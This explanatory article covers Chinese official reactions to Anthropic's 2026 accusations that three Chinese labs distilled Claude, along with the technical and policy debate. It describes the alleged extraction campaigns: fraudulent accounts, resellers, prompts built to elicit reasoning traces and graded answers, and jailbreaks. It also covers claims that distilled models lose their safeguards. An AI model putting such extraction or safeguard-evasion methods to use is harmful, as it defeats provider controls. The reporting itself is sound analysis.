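# Chinese official and media reactions to Anthropic's distillation accusations of February 2026

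## What distillation is and what Anthropic alleged

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It alleged that they had collected more than 16 million answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI researchers call training one model on another's answers distillation. Much of the argument that followed in China was about that word, because it covers both a common method of AI research and the conduct Anthropic alleged.

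DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, shook stock markets early in 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones. Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language models, a video generator and a popular app for talking to fictional characters. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### How distillation works

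Distillation means training one AI model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the "teacher"). A developer who wants a student to get better at repairing faulty code, for example, writes many prompts that exercise that skill, sends them to the teacher and discards the poor replies. The developer then trains the student on the remaining replies. The student predicts each reply one fragment of a word at a time, and after each prediction the training program slightly adjusts the student's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the teacher's actual wording more probable. With enough training, the student responds to similar new prompts more like the teacher would.

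The developer never obtains the teacher's parameters, a point Helen Toner (2026) stressed in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and formerly sat on the board of OpenAI, told senators that nobody can steal a whole model by distillation. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model.

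The term once had a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large, slow model into a small one that a company could afford to run for many users. Their models classified things by giving a probability to every class, including the wrong ones. For a picture of a BMW, such a model might give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These small probabilities contain much of what the large model has learned about which things resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" alone leaves out. The researchers therefore trained the small model to match all of the large model's probabilities, which they called "soft targets".

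To make the small numbers count, they softened them. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for class $i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the "temperature", is normally 1. Take invented scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At $T=1$ the probabilities come to about 99.7, 0.25 and 0.005 per cent, and the student has next to nothing to learn from the last two. At $T=5$ they come to about 70, 21 and 9 per cent, and the resemblance between cars and trucks is now plain in the training data. The student trains at the raised temperature and goes back to 1 for use.

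On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In a further trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the material they used for the transfer. Once they had corrected a single setting, the smaller network still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, having learned about them entirely from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

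None of the three Chinese companies could have done this to Claude, because a paying customer receives text without the full table of probabilities behind each word. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the technical form of distillation is not possible through a commercial service. Lambert says that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic, or model-generated, data. Toner draws the same distinction between the 2015 method and today's.

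In the looser sense of distillation, Lambert would arguably count any synthetic data from a model the developer does not own. This sense also covers uses where the student never imitates the teacher's text. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards the better attempts. The stronger model may supply only the tasks, or only the scores. Anthropic's accusation included all of these uses, and its totals do not separate them.

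### The post of 23 February

Anthropic made the accusation in a blog post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). "Distillation attack" is Anthropic's term for distillation by a competitor without permission. The post counts exchanges, each made up of one request to Claude and the reply. Anthropic gave the following figures and aims for each company.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Share of the total | What the company sought, by Anthropic's account |
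|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | Reasoning on varied tasks; marking of answers; politically safe versions of sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 21% | Reasoning and tool use in multi-step tasks; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | Coding in multi-step tasks; use and coordination of software tools |

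The three figures add up to 16.55 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the alleged traffic, while DeepSeek, which Anthropic listed first and most Western readers would have recognised, accounted for about one exchange in 110. The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding, and they are rough because each figure is a minimum, but the differences are so large that no plausible correction would change the proportions much.

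Anthropic described three kinds of prompts that it attributed to DeepSeek. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step, which would produce examples of reasoning for a student model to copy. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it served as the judge in reinforcement learning. The third kind asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic said DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

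Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of different types and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

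Anthropic said all three companies reached Claude through commercial resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. It said it had traced each campaign to its company "with high confidence", mainly using technical data sent with requests. It based the charge of distillation on patterns across many prompts. Anthropic said that a request to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent on its own, but that variations of it had arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

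Lambert considered DeepSeek's part of the 16 million exchanges small. In training a language model, 150,000 samples are barely enough for a substantial experiment, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on whichever DeepSeek model they went into. If each exchange ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), as Lambert assumed, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected some 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where such data would go. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange, but even a tenth of that length would leave a useful amount of data.

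The size of a distillation effort is only a rough guide to its benefit. Interconnects notes many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and the most demanding part of reinforcement learning requires the student to generate its own attempts, which another model can't supply. Anthropic claimed that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Lambert thought Anthropic's concern was fair but would not call distillation a crucial factor. Toner thought distillation gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Anthropic's post can't settle the disagreement because it reports the number of requests but not how much they improved any Chinese model.

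### What Anthropic conceded and what it objected to

Anthropic called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and gave the example of AI companies that distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way, according to Toner, and academics commonly distil from commercial models for research. Anthropic's complaint was that competitors had distilled its models through fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and had gained abilities that others had paid to develop, at a fraction of the cost and time.

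Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force from 8 October 2025, forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". They also allow use only in the regions Anthropic supports. The terms that Anthropic (2024) set for business customers on a cloud platform already contained a rule against training competing models.

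A user can break one of these rules without breaking the others. An American start-up that trained a rival model on Claude's answers, using an account in its own name, would break only the rule on training. An engineer at a Chinese company who used Claude through a reseller to fix a spreadsheet would break the regional rule without distilling anything. Anthropic alleged that the three companies had broken both rules and hidden who they were. Defending distillation as a technique therefore answers only part of the accusation, and Anthropic had already conceded a good deal on that part.

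The rules are also contract terms, which give Anthropic a weaker claim than ownership would. Anthropic's consumer terms give customers who comply with them whatever rights Anthropic has in Claude's answers, but the words "if any" leave open whether such rights exist. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that the US Copyright Office requires a human author for copyright, and that lawyers at the firm Winston & Strawn doubted whether an AI company holds copyright in what its models produce. Without copyright, any remedy would have to come from enforcing the terms of service. Anthropic's language is consistent with this, since it wrote of "illicit" extraction and of fraud but did not call the conduct theft.

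Besides alleging a breach of contract, Anthropic argued that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. It also said Chinese companies could pass the copied abilities on to military and surveillance bodies. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and so strengthens the case for American export controls on them.

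### The months before

When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, its rules already barred them from using Claude for any purpose, directly or through subsidiaries. China was already outside Anthropic's supported regions before *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September 2025, extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from such regions, wherever they operate. This included any organisation that those companies own more than half of, directly or indirectly, so a Chinese company could no longer buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described this as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, though only the ownership test was new in Anthropic's rules. The announcement mostly concerned Chinese intelligence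 and military services, but it also gave distillation as a reason for the change.

On 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI made a similar accusation in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies, using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences. OpenAI also claimed that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had begun to investigate DeepSeek soon after the release of its model R1 in January 2025. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, called distillation part of a Communist Party playbook of "steal, copy, and kill". At about the same time, Google disclosed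 that it had disrupted attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts.

Toner judged Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of the three. OpenAI had written to lawmakers about DeepSeek, while Anthropic addressed the public and gave a figure for each of the three companies it named. Anthropic made further accusations later in the year. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported one made in June against operators linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, over a campaign that would have been larger than the three February campaigns combined.

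Anthropic published its February post at 6 p.m. UTC on the 23rd. That was 2 a.m. on the 24th in Beijing, a few hours before officials, company staff and editors were due back from the Spring Festival holiday. The holiday had run for nine days, from 15 to 23 February, according to the Beijing government's *9 Days off in a Row For Upcoming Spring Festival Holiday* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) has the same time stamp as the post, which suggests that Anthropic had briefed reporters in advance.

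## What the Chinese embassy and foreign ministry said

Within a day of Anthropic's post, the Chinese embassy in Washington gave Reuters a statement that appeared in a story about DeepSeek's alleged use of banned Nvidia chips. Readers have often mistaken it for Beijing's reply to Anthropic. The story, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), quoted a senior Trump administration official who said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's best chips, which US export controls bar the company from shipping to China. The embassy said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", "expansive use of export controls", ideological dividing lines, and the politicising of trade and technology.

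That story mentions distillation only near the end, where the official added that the new model had probably also relied on distilling American models, echoing allegations by OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not mention Moonshot or MiniMax.

Reuters did not print its question to the embassy, so the reporter may have mentioned distillation too, but the wording of the reply suggests the question was about chips. In February 2025, when a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the worldwide attention to DeepSeek, he objected to ideological lines, overstretching national security and politicising trade and technology, according to MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek* (2025). The embassy made the same objections and added one about export controls, so it seems to have adapted a stock answer to a question about chips. A shorter version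 of the story in the Deccan Herald places the embassy's sentence between Nvidia's refusal to comment and a note that the US Commerce Department, which enforces the chip rules, had not responded.

The embassy seems to have made no separate statement on Anthropic in February. Babu (2026) reported for Reuters, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, that the three companies did not immediately respond, and included no comment from any Chinese official. John Liu wrote in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that CNN had approached the three companies, and Fox News did the same. Quite possibly none of these reporters asked the embassy.

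### "I'm not familiar with that"

The French news agency AFP asked about Anthropic's accusations at the foreign ministry's regular press conference on 24 February, the first working day after the Spring Festival holiday. According to China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026), AFP said Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "illegally extracting capabilities" from Claude and had called this a national security risk, and asked whether the ministry wished to comment. Mao Ning, the spokeswoman, answered, "I'm not familiar with that."

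Anthropic had argued that illicitly distilled models create "significant national security risks". Chinese diplomats often respond to such claims with a stock phrase about overstretching national security. Mao did not use it when answering AFP's question, although it would have fit.

Earlier in the same press conference, a Reuters reporter had asked whether the American official's claim about the Blackwell chips was accurate, and whether Chinese firms had any way of using such chips without violating the export controls. Mao said she was not familiar with that either, but added that China had "more than once made clear its principled position" on American chip exports.

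Chinese spokespeople often say they are not familiar with something, which need not mean they have not heard of it, and they usually add a further comment. The next day Mao said she was "not familiar with the specifics" of a Russian claim that Britain and France planned to give Ukraine nuclear weapons, then set out China's view that nobody must use such weapons. On 26 March her colleague Lin Jian said he was not familiar with a report that China had barred two executives of the AI firm Manus from leaving the country, and referred AFP to the competent authorities. In September Mao said she was not familiar with the specifics of an American hacking tool aimed at the Chinese app WeChat, and added that China opposes the malicious use of AI.

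The closest comparison is an answer from September 2025, also about Anthropic, which had just extended its ban to Chinese-owned firms abroad. Guo Jiakun said he was not familiar with the situation, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, and then said China had consistently opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of science, technology and trade. The ministry could have reused this reply five months later, but Mao did not. Of these six answers, hers on the distillation accusation is the only one that ends with the disclaimer.

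Transcripts from China's Foreign Ministry show no further mention of Anthropic that week, though the ministry publishes them itself and could have left an exchange out. On 25 February, the ministry answered questions about nuclear tests, British sanctions and the German chancellor's visit. The 26 February briefing dealt with Germany, Iran and Korea.

The following day, a reporter from Hubei Media Group, a Chinese outlet, said that China now had more than five million valid domestic invention patents and about three fifths of the world's AI patents, and that some observers saw this as evidence of China's commitment to protecting intellectual property. Mao could have used the question to rebut Anthropic. According to the Foreign Ministry's transcript, she talked about the robots at the televised Spring Festival gala, new year greetings made with the video generator Seedance 2.0, and China's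 openness to exchange, but did not mention the American accusations.

### What the ministry talked about in March

On 2 March the ministry spoke at length about American AI companies. Shenzhen TV asked Mao about press reports that the US Department of War was negotiating with leading AI companies over automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks, to find flaws that the United States could exploit in a conflict. Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry* (2026) dates the exchange to that Monday's briefing, and the ministry posted it separately the next morning.

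Mao called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace". In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), she said that even before AI was developed, the United States had attacked China's critical infrastructure and prepared positions inside it for later use. She accused the US government of asking technology companies to serve its military and political aims. Mao said China had expressed its concern through several channels and would protect itself "with all measures necessary".

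This question was also based on press reports, at least one of which cited an unnamed source, and it also involved American AI companies. The source had defended the Pentagon's plans as a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails", which is similar to what Anthropic had said about distilled models. Mao answered the part about what the American government intended to do to China but did not address the source's remark.

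The second occasion, on 26 March, was friendlier. The Chinese news site The Paper asked about a report by the Boao Forum, a conference held in China, that described global AI development as shifting eastward. The reporter cited Seedance 2.0 and a "widely acclaimed" model from MiniMax as examples of China's progress. A month before, Anthropic had attributed most of the alleged exchanges to MiniMax. In the reply published by China's Foreign Ministry, Lin Jian said the industry had over 6,200 AI companies and a core industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan. He credited this success to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and to a vision of development for shared benefit. He did not name MiniMax, and nobody at the briefing brought up where the model's abilities might have come from.

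At these two briefings, the ministry's spokespeople discussed AI at some length without addressing Anthropic's charge, though the subject may have come up at another briefing in March. Lin's sentence about self-reliance was repeated almost word for word in September in answer to a similar charge.

### After the White House memo

By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect distillation by competitors, according to a Bloomberg report recounted by a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

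On 23 April, the White House took up the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo to government agencies that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil leading American AI systems. According to *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (Alper and Khanna, 2026), the memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. That week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would allow sanctions for this kind of extraction.

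The embassy in Washington now replied to a distillation charge directly. News outlets quoted the reply in three ways:

| Outlet | The embassy's words |
|---|---|
| Reuters | It opposed "the baseless allegations" |
| Associated Press | It opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." |
| PC Gamer | The accusations were "pure slander" |

The AP text in WYSU's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) identifies the speaker as embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu. The harshest phrase appears in PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*, which drew on the Financial Times for its account of the memo. All three reports also quote the embassy as saying China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, so they probably quoted different parts of one statement or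 close variants of it.

The foreign ministry in Beijing responded the next day. When Bloomberg asked about the White House's accusation of "industrial-scale stealing", spokesperson Guo Jiakun called such allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry". According to the ministry's transcript, he also urged the United States to discard bias and stop containing China's science and technology.

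*China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gave the same answer in stronger English. It described the claims as "utterly groundless" and said Guo opposed "smear and defamation". Both texts translate the same Chinese remarks, so the strength of the English wording partly reflects the translators' choices and is an imperfect measure of how far China's position hardened.

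Even so, the official Chinese response had clearly changed since February, though the accusation had changed little. Anthropic had already alleged large campaigns run through fraudulent accounts, but in April the accusation came from the US government.

Satter reported for Reuters that a State Department cable dated 24 April told American diplomats around the world to warn foreign governments about Chinese AI models distilled from American ones. TechRadar pointed out that the cable directly accused companies, whereas the White House had accused China. The cable mentioned the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. According to the cable, models made this way look as good as the originals on selected tests without matching their full performance, and the campaigns strip out safety protections. The cable also said that Washington was sending Beijing a separate demarche, or formal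 diplomatic representation. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### July and September

The evidence from July is mixed on whether China's diplomats grew steadily harsher. On 18 July, two days after Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin spoke at a meeting on global AI governance in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), he spoke about openness, security and a new international AI organisation that China wants other countries to join. The ministry's account does not mention distillation or American accusations.

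Four days later Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model* (TVB News, 2026) called Fable Anthropic's most sophisticated model. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same day. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesperson, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said that "relevant individuals in the United States" should stop smearing China's achievements in AI. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 has the same phrase in Chinese. In April Guo had addressed "the U.S." as a whole. Liu Chang's wording limited the complaint to particular officials, but this softened it little because they were the president's science adviser and the Treasury secretary.

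China's commerce ministry also replied in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes that statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation against Moonshot.

On 8 September three American security agencies, including the FBI, published an advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. AFP asked Mao Ning about it the next day. This time the answer was four sentences long and opened with Lin's line from March about self-reliance. According to China's Foreign Ministry, Mao then asked the American side to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China" and to act on what the two presidents had agreed. She ended by calling for the two countries, as major powers in AI, to "step up cooperation". China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) worded the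 request about allegations as "refrain from making unfounded accusations".

The threat of retaliation came from the commerce ministry, which on the same day promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* observed that Mao's answer did not address any of the advisory's specifics: the allegations against each company, the technical account of how they routed their requests, and the claim that they bought premium subscriptions in bulk. Likewise, in April and July the diplomats called the charges baseless and affirmed China's respect for intellectual property, but in the quoted remarks they did not say that any company had refrained from using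 Claude, or dispute any figures. Such general denials are some evidence of the government's position but almost none of what the companies did.

"Hardening" fits the period from February to April, when the diplomats moved from no comment to flat denial. It fits less well afterwards, since Mao's words in September were if anything milder than Guo's in April. The harsh vocabulary was also not new. In June 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) reported that China's defence ministry had objected to "slander and smear" after an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military.

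### Why so little in February?

The ministry has not explained Mao's answer of 24 February, so any explanation must be inferred from timing and from how its spokespeople handled other questions.

The simplest explanation for Mao's reply is the holiday. Anthropic's post had appeared only that night, before officials were back at work, and she may have had no prepared line. A question about Blackwell chips, asked at equally short notice, got nearly the same reply. But the holiday can explain only the first day. By 27 February the ministry had had most of a working week to prepare a response, and Mao used a question about patents to talk about robots. However, no reporter asked her about Anthropic again, and a spokesperson who expects an awkward story to fade has little reason to bring it up.

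A second possibility is that the ministry saw no need to answer a private company. On 25 February, one day after the brief reply to AFP, Mao dismissed a US assistant secretary of state's charge that China had tested nuclear weapons as "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless". When the White House adopted the distillation charge in April, Guo rejected it within a day in similar terms. This explanation fits the timing best, but two other cases fit it poorly. The Blackwell claim came from an American official, though an unnamed one, and Mao said hardly more about it than about Anthropic's accusations. Guo had also commented on Anthropic's own business rules in September 2025, when no government was involved either.

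If the planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping restrained the ministry, it did so very selectively. Beijing may have wanted to avoid a new quarrel during the preparations. At the briefing on 24 February, Bloomberg asked Mao to confirm that Trump would visit China from 31 March to 2 April, and she said only that the two sides were in communication. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, made a similar argument about the American side in April, saying that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before meeting Xi. But on 27 February Mao said the United States was using a "so-called 'China threat'" as a pretext for its military deployment in Asia, and on 2 March she made her remarks about cyberattacks, both within five weeks of the expected visit. Guo's denial in April came 20 days before the new date, 14 May. Summit preparations may have done more to soften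 Mao's words in September, when she appealed to the presidents' understandings 15 days before they were due to meet again.

The companies' silence could also have been a factor. When Mao was asked on 24 February about two Panama Canal ports that the authorities there had taken from the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison, she pointed to the company's statement and promised to protect its rights. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had given her no such statement, so denying the charge for them would have meant vouching for facts the ministry might not know. However, the three companies still had not replied to Reuters when the State Department named them in April, and by then Guo had already called the allegations groundless.

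The second explanation, that the accuser was a private company, therefore fits best, though the holiday may help explain why Mao said so little that day. But on 14 September the ministry did answer a question about an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued limits on chip sales to China. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei was still a private citizen, but his essay addressed American policy, and Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI ten days later.

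## The objection to export controls and to a broad notion of national security

In its February statement to Reuters, the embassy objected to drawing ideological lines, overstretching the concept of national security, expansive export controls and politicising trade and technology. These objections were probably aimed at American chip policy, but they apply equally to what Anthropic had argued about security and export controls.

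### What the four complaints mean

"Overstretching" translates the Chinese verb *fanhua* (泛化), to generalise. Yang Yunxia, who headed the school of Marxism at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, defined the practice in a 2021 article, *当代霸权国家经济安全泛化及中国的应对* (roughly, "How today's hegemonic states overstretch economic security, and China's response"). Yang wrote that hegemonic states widen what counts as economic security, the fields where they apply the idea, the range of things they review and the exceptions they claim from the rules. The exceptions matter because trade agreements commonly let a state set aside its commitments to protect its security, so a government that defines security broadly enough can avoid almost any of them.

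Vice President JD Vance said in Paris that "authoritarian regimes" were using AI to control their citizens. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, then objected to drawing ideological lines, which means judging a technology by the political system of the country it comes from (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*). Anthropic's post is open to the same objection because it warned of what "authoritarian governments" could do with distilled models and described some foreign labs as subject to Communist Party control.

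Export controls are expansive, in the embassy's sense, when they cover goods or buyers that pose no danger. When the Biden administration issued new rules on AI exports in January 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said they split the world into tiers and deprived developing countries of the right to progress (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*). In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China as well. In a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), John Moolenaar described this as closing a loophole.

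Politicising means turning a matter companies could settle among themselves into a contest between states. According to Xinhua, China's commerce ministry made this complaint about distillation itself in September, calling the practice "a normal technical and commercial issue" and accusing Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power.

The complaints about ideology and politics concern motive, and a government with poor motives may still be right about a danger. The complaints about overstretching the concept of national security and about expansive controls are easier to judge, because they concern whether a measure fits the danger it is meant to address.

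### A phrase for many disputes

Yang's article quotes an official statement that China "has always opposed" American overstretching of national security, so the phrase was already familiar by 2021. Fortune (2023) reported that Mao Ning used it in February 2023 about bans on the video app TikTok on government devices. She used it again after the US Commerce Department reportedly barred DeepSeek from its staff's devices, according to *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues* (Zhou, 2025). Guo also applied it to Britain, over British doubts about a Chinese wind-turbine factory, according to Xinhua's *China warns UK against overstretching national security concept* (2025). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* reports its use in July 2026 about an American ban on imported humanoid robots.

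In November 2026, a reporter asked Mao about Nvidia H200 chips that Northwestern Polytechnical, Yang's university, had reportedly bought despite American export controls. Mao said she was not aware of the specific situation but repeated the objection to overstretching the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

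Chinese officials' stock objection that the United States defines national security too broadly can be correct. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, gave examples in a speech to businesspeople in April 2026, which CGTN (2026) reported. Xie accepted that protecting national security is legitimate, but asked where the "spy equipment" in Chinese cranes was and how Chinese garlic could threaten anyone's security. The garlic example supports his objection because it is hard to see how garlic could do such harm, while it is easy to see how chips that can train a military AI system could. Chinese officials use the same words about both, so the wording alone does not show which American measures go too far.

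### From distillation to chip controls

Fast Chinese progress is an awkward fact for supporters of export controls, since it suggests that clever engineering can make up for missing chips. Anthropic offered a different explanation, and its argument runs as follows:

1. The Chinese companies' advances depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models.
2. Extraction at scale requires advanced chips.
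3. Restricting chips therefore limits both the training these companies do directly and the amount they can distil.
4. Distillation therefore strengthens the case for export controls.

In December 2025, two months before Anthropic published its distillation evidence, its head of national security was already telling senators that chips were central to competition with China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also said that Chinese labs used distillation to "compensate for their deficit in compute", meaning processing power.

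Anthropic gave the least support to the opening premise, since it published no measurement of how much any Chinese model improved. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions on all three companies, concedes that the gain from a given campaign is hard to measure from outside.

The premise about chips conflates querying Claude with training a model on its replies. Querying Claude doesn't require the user to have advanced chips, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners provide. The user needs an account and a way to pay. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren 2026) describes a grey market that supplies both to customers in mainland China, at prices as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones. Some resellers also sell Chinese model makers records of customers' requests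 and Claude's replies, so a lab may be able to collect training data without querying Claude itself.

Training a model on the replies does take chips, though perhaps not very many. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. Suppose a lab has a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time (an invented figure) and trains it once on 400 billion tokens, the top of Nathan Lambert's estimate for what Moonshot and MiniMax collected together. That comes to

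$$6 \times (3\times10^{10}) \times (4\times10^{11}) \approx 7\times10^{22}$$

operations. An Nvidia H100, from the generation before Blackwell, manages perhaps $4\times10^{14}$ a second in practice, so 256 of them would finish in a little over a week. A larger model would need proportionally more, but a lab with a few thousand chips could still do the job.

A chip shortage would hurt mainly in reinforcement learning, because generating the student model's own attempts takes most of the computing power, as Lambert points out in Interconnects. Chip controls would therefore limit what a lab could do with 16 million replies far more than how many replies it could gather, and Anthropic reported the number gathered.

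Tighter controls might even increase that number. Lambert describes paying for access to someone else's model as one of the few ways a lab with more money than chips can get more computing done, and thinks it is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Chan likewise presented distillation as a way for Chinese labs to improve their models despite limited computing power. If they are right, a lab that loses access to chips has more reason to query Claude, a possibility Anthropic doesn't address in its post.

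Kevin Xu's newsletter Interconnected offered a rival explanation in June, in which chips matter less. It argued that independent Chinese labs distil because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology groups can draw on their sister companies' data. Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling. Later that month Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, one of the largest groups, of doing so. This weakens the explanation somewhat, though a lab with plenty of one kind of data may still be short of another.

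Distillation can be read as evidence that the export controls work or that they leak, and the Reuters story with the embassy's statement supports both readings. Saif Khan, a former White House official, took DeepSeek's alleged use of smuggled Blackwells as a sign of a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips, which would be expected if the controls were hurting. But by the same account, the smuggled chips had got past the controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found other gaps, including large lawful purchases of advanced chips and the use of cloud services to get around the rules. Just Security adds that distillation undercuts the controls through software, by giving Chinese labs some of what the missing chips would have given them.

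These readings are compatible, since a restriction can hinder even the people who evade it. But Anthropic's version is very hard to refute. On that reading, the controls are working if Chinese labs fall behind, and if the labs keep up, they must have distilled and the controls should be tighter. Only an independent measure of how much distillation contributes to the labs' progress would make the claim testable.

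Export controls can be justified even if the distillation argument for them is weak. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs, but still thinks that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation. In December, Chhabra based the case for controls mainly on the hardware gap, saying that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. People who find that persuasive don't need the distillation figures, which also give those who disagree little reason to change sides.

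### Would a distilled model lose its safeguards?

Anthropic's other warning doesn't depend on chips. The company said that distilled models would probably lose Claude's safeguards and that their capabilities could then reach military and surveillance users.

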